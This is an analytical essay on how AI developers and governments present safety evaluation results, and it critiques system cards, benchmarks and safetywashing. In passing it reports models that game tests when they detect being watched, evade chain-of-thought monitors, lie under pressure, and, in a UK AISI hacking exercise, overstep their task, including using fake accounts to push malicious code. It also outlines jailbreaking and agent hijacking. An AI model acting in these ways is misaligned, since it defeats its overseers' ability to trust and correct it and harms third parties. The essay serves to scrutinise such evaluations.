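# Safety evaluation results as marketing and as competitive signals between AI developers and states

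## What safety evaluations measure and who uses the results

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do harm, resists misuse, or behaves as its developer and users intend. The companies that build the most capable models test them before release and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and who should have access to it. Some nonprofit groups and government institutes also run their own tests. Developers report their results in a system card, which they publish with a new model and which can run to more than 200 pages. Few people read a whole card. Most see the results later, in launch announcements, news stories, sales material, investor documents, or a government's statement about a rival country's models.

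The results are easy to misread, because a high score means more danger on some tests and more safety on others.

### Three kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harm a model could help someone cause, so a high score is a safety concern. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, ran this test on a model released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Refusals would make a model look less capable than it is, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without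 safeguards.

The virology score is evidence of the model's knowledge, but building a weapon takes much more than knowledge. Experts working with the model on longer planning exercises found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one.

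A safeguard test measures whether a model, or the filters around it, will refuse or block harmful requests. It may include jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse) and agent hijacking (planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that it abandons its user's task). Fable 5.1 has two layers of filters against hacking requests. A probe flags internal model activity that looks related to cybersecurity, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic measured the share of a set of harmful examples that the filters flagged. A higher score on this test means a safer product, and Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale. A filter that blocked everything would score just as well, so Anthropic also measured how often the filters stopped harmless work. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than its predecessor,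 Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model deceives, oversteps its instructions or otherwise acts against the wishes of its developer or user. Anthropic's main one is an automated audit, which puts the model through staged situations and scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. On this audit, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, and better than Mythos 5.

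Alignment scores are the hardest of the three to trust, because a model may notice the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a figure for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and linked those signs to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. An outside experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea. In an environment that tempts a model to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to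 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice called the result tentative, but it suggests that a good alignment score may partly reflect how a model behaves when it thinks it is being watched.

### How one result supports two claims

A developer can use a dangerous-capability score commercially whether it is high or low. It can call a model safe if the model does badly on a hacking test, or powerful if the model does well, in which case it can perhaps take credit for caution too.

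In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right tools or prompting. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% reflected the first set-up more than the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a low score can be some evidence of a model's limits if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out an ability, but they thought that evaluations at the time fell short of this.

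High scores also need careful interpretation. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test that uses flaws in Firefox 147, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, and it attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence. Its 98% success rate therefore does not measure how often it could break into a real user's browser.

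Anthropic cited the model's performance on its hacking tests as a reason for extra safeguards. In the same document, it described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released and said they power Claude Security, a code-scanning product available to every enterprise customer. People who use the general version, Fable 5.1, get little of this capability. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the requests that Fable 5.1's filters flag, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs at nearly the same level as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

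### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Among outside evaluators, the nonprofit METR studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether those abilities could lead to catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

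The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more attention to the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It was renamed again in 2026, as shown on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, though an assessment listed there still uses the abbreviation CAISI. Its tasks include evaluating both American and "adversary" systems, assessing the state of international competition, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. That last task gives it a stake in how foreign models score, however good its tests are. It lost its director in July 2026,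 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

People disagree about how independent outside evaluators are. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, objects that developers decide whether evaluators get access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. It quotes METR's chief executive as saying that in METR's work up to then, nondisclosure agreements had left it without formal authorisation to alert anyone. One reply to the essay was that lawmakers will find it easier to require outside testing if the testers already exist.

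Evaluators sometimes publish unfavourable results even when a developer has given them access to its model. On August 4, 2026, UK AISI published a report on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network while it had real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October.

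### From the test to the legislator

The developer decides which safety evaluations to run. Anthropic may leave out expensive exercises, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, if the model does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It has retired one hacking benchmark that had become too easy, and it intends to drop a test on evading DNA-order screening because it doubts that good scores on it predict working viruses. These reasons are sensible, but they are the developer's own, and when the developer drops a test from the system card, readers can no longer follow the results from one model to the next.

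In its card, Anthropic generally takes figures for rival companies' models from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. Even within one company, how models rank can depend on the version of the test. On the old version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On an updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard such differences as meaningful, which seems right, but a chart of either version would still show one model ahead.

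Someone also has to decide what a score means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher biology score would have triggered the next threshold, but, as a regular reviewer of system cards, still thinks most of the decisions have been good.

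Developers tend to shorten evaluation results when they publicise them. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted-access model. In the text of the launch post, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to Opus 4.8's, and referred readers to the card for the full assessment. Both statements can be accurate, but the launch text omits the less flattering comparison with Mythos Preview.

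Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian review of the same card, notes that UK AISI tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers judged that Anthropic had disclosed this result, but inconspicuously and under a reassuring headline. They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. They found similar problems in the cards from OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons with competitors.

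News stories have room for even less detail. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) opened by describing a "safer" model, then mentioned its safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. A reader could easily take "safer" to cover alignment as well. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, costs structures and safeguards* (2026) listed adjusted safety interventions alongside lower costs and new privacy features for business users, and suggested that this could be the new playbook for a release. Anthropic gives buyers much the same message in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which presents the safeguards as what allows the company to offer Fable to all users.

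Investors and legislators are less directly involved in testing and use the results for other purposes. An investor may take a high hacking score as a sign of a technical lead, and a strong safeguard result as a sign that the product will stay on sale. A legislator may take the same hacking score as a reason for new rules or, if the model is Chinese, for tighter export controls. Developers that claim to have built a powerful model therefore risk government restrictions. Simula noted that, at the time of its review, a US export-control directive citing national security had led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user.

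### "Safetywashing" and how to check a claim

Critics call exaggerated safety claims "safetywashing". Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term on the forum LessWrong by analogy with greenwashing, such as an oil company spending little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted more resources, more people would misleadingly present their projects as helping with it. A commenter recalled hearing the term in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl may have popularized it rather than coined it. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, described tactics such as focusing on whichever idea of safety is most convenient, or presenting other desirable qualities of an AI system as safety.

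A reader of Vaintrob's post objected that the analogy fails in an important respect, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions but AI safety has no agreed measure. The reader worried that the charge of safetywashing could therefore be used to attack people who favour a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the worry but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare are as clear as the objection implied. Researchers have since tried to test the charge statistically by checking whether scores on safety benchmarks simply track general ability.

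The objection is a good one. It means that a sceptic can rarely refute a safety claim by producing the true figure. What a sceptic can do is ask how the published figure came about:

1. Who chose the tests?
2. Who chose the comparison?
3. Who controlled publication?
4. Could the publisher have lost by the result?

For the alignment audit of Mythos 5, the answer to the first three questions is Anthropic. For the hacking exercise of August 2026, UK AISI set the task and published the finding, and Anthropic had to respond. The fourth question matters most, because a result that could only have helped its publisher gives outsiders little reason to change their minds. Anthropic reported some unfavourable results in the September card. It found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very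 low" to "low". Reporting these results makes the rest of the card more credible, although a company that sells itself partly on caution also gains from looking candid.

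## Developers' claims to have the safest or best-aligned model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly claimed that each new model was safer than their own last one, not that it was the safest on the market. OpenAI's headline safety claims for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, all compared it with the company's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies made much bolder claims about ability. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it said it believed the model was the best in the world for scientists, and it put the model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

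Anthropic's strongest claim of the year was also limited to its own models. It called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", which could be true even if every competitor's model were better aligned. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, points out that Anthropic also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both statements can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

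### What the launch material contains

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page reports results on 14 benchmarks, most of them alongside results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. None of the benchmarks measures alignment or how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic calls the model's safeguards robust but gives no figure for them, and refers readers to the system card.

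Two of the benchmarks measure hacking ability, which has some bearing on safety, but Anthropic lists them as strengths. It reports a CyScenarioBench score of 76.3% for its own model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores come from different sets of tasks, so Anthropic's lead could partly reflect easier tasks. The 76.3% is also the score of Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, so a customer who buys the product on the page does not get that level of hacking ability.

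OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on safety and alignment between its sections on cybersecurity capabilities and pricing. In the system card, OpenAI gave both models dangerous-capability ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and gave only Astra a rating of High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

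When OpenAI compared its model with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, it noted that Fable's leaderboard results on the professional-work test left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, Newsroom America reported. The likely cause is Anthropic's safeguards, which pass flagged queries to a weaker model. If so, a buyer comparing the two models would have seen the effect of those safeguards only as missing test results.

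Google documents its models differently from the other two developers. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), Google DeepMind describes model cards as a source of essential information, including safety performance, and says it may update them. For the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Comparisons with the other developers therefore have to use both documents.

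OpenAI's seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains the fullest set of safety claims. According to OpenAI, the model resists jailbreaks and planted instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, is better aligned, takes fewer destructive actions in workplace settings, and responds more safely to risky requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI gives a numerical test result only for the alignment claim. It also reports a fall in "monitorability", meaning that it has become harder to catch the model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

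OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more informative than the overview. It has sections on alignment evaluations that the overview doesn't mention, by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception in AI models. The card's allocation of space is also hard to call promotional, since it gives about 28 pages to monitorability, which got worse, and about 23 to alignment, which OpenAI says got better.

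Other 2026 claims also compare models within the same family, with one exception. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark (a test of resistance to planted instructions) from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. Because an outside company built the benchmark, it can also be used to test other developers' models.

| Model | Claim | Source of the test | Compared with |
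|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mythos 5 | Low level of misaligned behaviour | Anthropic | Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Best result yet against prompt injection | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | Earlier results on the benchmark |
| Sonnet 5 | Better on most alignment measures | Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 |

### From 54,000 coding tasks to "better aligned"

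The first row of the table shows how many steps can separate a test from a headline. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's own use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and counted how often Astra's behaviour was flagged for higher-severity misalignment. OpenAI says Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports this under the heading that Astra is better aligned.

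The design has a real advantage. Tasks from ordinary work look less like a test than a staged temptation does, so the model has less reason to put on its best behaviour. But a flag is a detection, and the number of detections depends on two things: how often the model misbehaves, and how often the monitor notices. Leaving false alarms aside,

flags = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected.

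Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, while the newer one misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 40. The number of flags would halve even though misbehaviour fell by only a fifth.

The numbers in the example above are invented, but the concern is based on OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's internal monitoring reads. If the simulation used a similar monitor, some of the missing flags may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor failed to catch. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. On everyday coding tasks, detection may have changed much less than in the example.

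The overview also gives the ratio without the flag counts, which determine how easily chance could explain the drop. Even with 54,000 tasks, a drop from 20 flags to 10 could easily come from chance, while a drop from 200 to 100 would be very unlikely to.

The result does support the narrower claim that OpenAI's checks flagged Astra less often than its predecessor on coding work like OpenAI's own. That is useful to know, but it does not show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini, how it behaves outside coding, or whether total risk has fallen. If people give the new model twice as many tasks, or let it work with less supervision, halving the rate may not reduce the harm.

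The tests also change. On September 22, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's change log that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Improving a flawed test is good practice, but anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check which version of the test each result comes from.

### A "low" rating and the incident that followed

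At launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, and an outside test of that claim followed within two months. Anthropic counted both deception by the model and cooperation with users who want to misuse it as misaligned behaviour, so a single overall level can hide which of the two a model is more prone to. Anthropic did not present a separate result for Fable 5, the public version, reasoning that it would be similarly aligned because the underlying model was the same.

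The alignment paragraph also left out some less flattering results in the card. Mythos 5 got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic saw room for improvement in parts of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its own Claude app. This protects people who use the app, but companies that build products on the model write their own instructions and would not necessarily get the fix.

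In a later hacking exercise by UK AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The conditions were unusual because, as Anthropic explained, the cyber safeguards it puts on its general-release models were off.

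This probably did not refute the word "low", taken literally, because an overall audit score is an average over many situations. If situations like UK AISI's made up one in a hundred, and the model misbehaved in 21% of them, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the average. The rating could be accurate and still give readers almost no information about the setting in which the model went on to affect real people. That seems a better criticism of the launch claim than calling it false.

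UK AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum describes the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. The second is getting harder to dismiss because, on Anthropic's own measure, the share of audit transcripts showing test awareness has risen for Mythos and also for the Opus models, from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema. If models get better at recognising tests as they get more capable, their alignment scores could rise without any change in how they behave outside tests.

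### Whether safety scores track general ability

In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Ren and colleagues raised the concern that many safety benchmarks may mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, do no safety work, and truthfully report higher safety scores.

To test this, they needed a single number for general ability. They took dozens of language models and collected their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single sum captured most of the variation. If z<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled score of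 model i on test j, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that test, the capability score of the model is

c<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>i1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>i2</sub> + … + w<sub>b</sub>z<sub>ib</sub>

for b tests. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. This compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest, and so on down the list. A value of 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. They also checked the safety scores against the amount of computing power used in training.

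Scores on many benchmarks correlated strongly with model ability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was much weaker for tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they answered more of its questions correctly.

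How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, was only weakly related to ability when measured by root-mean-square calibration error, but strongly related when measured by the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, only because the first is right more often.

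Greater ability can make a model safer. Someone asking for medical advice is better off with a model that repeats fewer myths, whatever the cause. But Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with how credit and research effort are assigned. If a score rises anyway as models grow, it cannot show that a company's safety team achieved anything, and the field may do better to work on problems that growth does not solve. A weak correlation between a benchmark's scores and general ability also proves little by itself, because random scores would easily pass the same test.

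*The MASK Benchmark*, a later paper by Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first uses neutral prompts to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie only when the answer contradicts the belief. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. That fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

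The 2026 system cards for Claude models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are better aligned. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, as the safetywashing hypothesis would predict. This gap also gives customers a safety reason to pay for the larger models. But Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, so newer models do not always score better.

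Nobody outside the companies can test whether most of these scores are safetywashing. The method of Ren and colleagues requires results from the same test on dozens of models. OpenAI's Codex simulation compared only Astra and Sol, and two models are too few for a correlation. Developers may have good reasons to score only their own models on private tests, but doing so keeps outsiders from getting the results they would need.

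### Whether the results support the conclusion

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had run a site grading AI companies on safety, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain how their dangerous-capability test results supported the conclusion that their models were not too dangerous. The results often looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain why, or say what result would have changed its conclusion. He also complained that the companies did too little to draw out what their models could do, and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much they had missed.

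Anthropic has since answered much of this criticism on alignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims with a core argument, followed by a section on limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A critic can now dispute a particular step in the argument, which Stein-Perlman could not easily do in 2025.

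Anthropic's third claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the training process, and the alignment assessment. It says each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim if they are independent. But experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on testers being able to detect when a model hides its motives. If testers cannot, both fail together, and the combined evidence is weaker than it looks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the argument Anthropic makes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though Anthropic had the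 right to veto publication.

The question is less settled for biology. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The results, which Mowshowitz quotes from the card, were mixed. No team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished within its 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody knows which number would have crossed it, which is essentially the complaint Stein-Perlman made 17 months earlier.

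When a model is close to a safety threshold, people disagree about whether it has crossed it. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold as understanding improves, but a company's claim to be below one is less credible when the company also sets the threshold, revises it and tests its own model against it.

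OpenAI made a smaller improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which separates the evaluations used to assess each level of biological capability from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which tests counted towards the rating. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards from four companies, proposes a fuller standard: an outsider should be able to follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. Anthropic's misalignment argument meets that standard fairly well, but the claim "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" does not, at least in the form most people will read.

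### The case for publishing the scores

Publishing safety results is still useful because it gives critics something to check. The argument over Mythos 5 was possible only because Anthropic had publicly committed to a rating before UK AISI reported. Published scores also put pressure on competitors, since a business worried about planted instructions can ask every supplier for its result on the same benchmark, and a supplier without one has to explain why. Even a self-serving comparison with an older model gives the developer a reason not to let the next model get worse.

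In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards to make the tests possible.

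Anthropic and OpenAI have each published results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but had concerns about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

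The exercise also showed why it is so hard to say which model is safer. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more and made more mistakes. Either company could have honestly claimed the better result, depending on whether errors were counted per question asked or per answer given. For example, a cautious model might answer 30 questions out of 100 and get 10 wrong, while a bolder one answers 95 and gets 30 wrong. The cautious model has a lower error rate per question asked (10% against 30%) but a slightly higher one per answer given (33% against 32%).

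A one-off exchange between two companies is not a system of independent testing, and both knew that the other would publish. But a competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults, so its praise is unusually credible. Unfortunately, the 2026 launch material compares rivals thoroughly on coding but offers little comparison on safety and alignment.

The best evidence that internal alignment tests are more than marketing is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised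 to do. Giving up a flagship release during a close race is expensive, and a company that treated alignment scores purely as advertising would have released the model and published a more favourable comparison.

OpenAI may have gained something too, since customers and regulators like to hear that a company will stop a launch, but that benefit seems small compared with what it lost by stopping this one. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor was good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. If the failed tests guided its development, passing them is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been, and a new test by someone else would be stronger evidence than either. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra in the performance figures that Newsroom America reported from the launch, so a buyer who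 saw only those figures would not know about the model in between.

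## Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous-capability result as a product launch

In April 2026, about half a year before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for doing badly on alignment tests, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it did very well on hacking tests. Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations instead of the public. It got heavy press coverage even though almost nobody could buy it, and some critics concluded that Anthropic's warning about the model was a form of advertising.

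### The April announcement

About two weeks before the launch, human error and a misconfigured website exposed a draft Anthropic blog post that called the model "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic. After the leak, Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent, but it could still decide how much to publicize the model.

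On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme to repair widely used software with it before attackers got similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens.

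Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic also said the model had written exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack, and had developed many of them without human help.

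According to the system card, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in each of ten tries, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative. The card also reports a score of 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, scored 0.67.

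*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had turned a set of flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. In the card, the 181 are successful trials on a Firefox test that starts a model from known crashes, the same test Mythos 5.1 later took. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed, so the figure does not represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. The gap between the models was still large. Mythos Preview did better than the older models even when Anthropic removed those two bugs, and it managed to use four different bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that one unreliably.

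A footnote in the card says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require the restriction, so the decision was a judgement call. The card also rated overall catastrophic risk as "low", while the launch page warned of severe fallout for economies, public safety and national security. The contrast is awkward, although the card was mainly rating risks from biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research.

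Anthropic also used the launch page to promote the model. Below the warnings, it reported that the model had the highest scores of any yet developed on a variety of coding tasks. It said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class at scale, once it had built safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the public. Axios pointed out that the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before releasing a public version. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic advertised it as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic priced both models 60% below Mythos Preview, at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of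 output. In October the company set up three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### UK AISI's tests and "The Last Ones"

UK AISI, a British government body, had no product to sell, so its results are the best check on Anthropic's. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers isolated puzzles and long simulated attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted.

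The simulated attack that drew the most attention, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first looking around a corporate network of about 20 machines to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

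"First model to finish" and "six steps further on average" describe the same runs, but the first sounds like a new kind of ability and the second like steady progress. Long chains of steps tend to produce this effect. Suppose, to simplify, that a model gets one try at each step and has the same chance p of succeeding every time. Its chance of finishing all 32 is

p<sup>32</sup>.

The chance of finishing is about 3% at p = 0.90 and about 27% at p = 0.96, so a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase how often a model finishes. This may also be why Mythos Preview looked ordinary on the easier puzzles and exceptional on the network. The result is no less important, since a real attacker also has to get through a whole chain.

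Ten attempts are few, however. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

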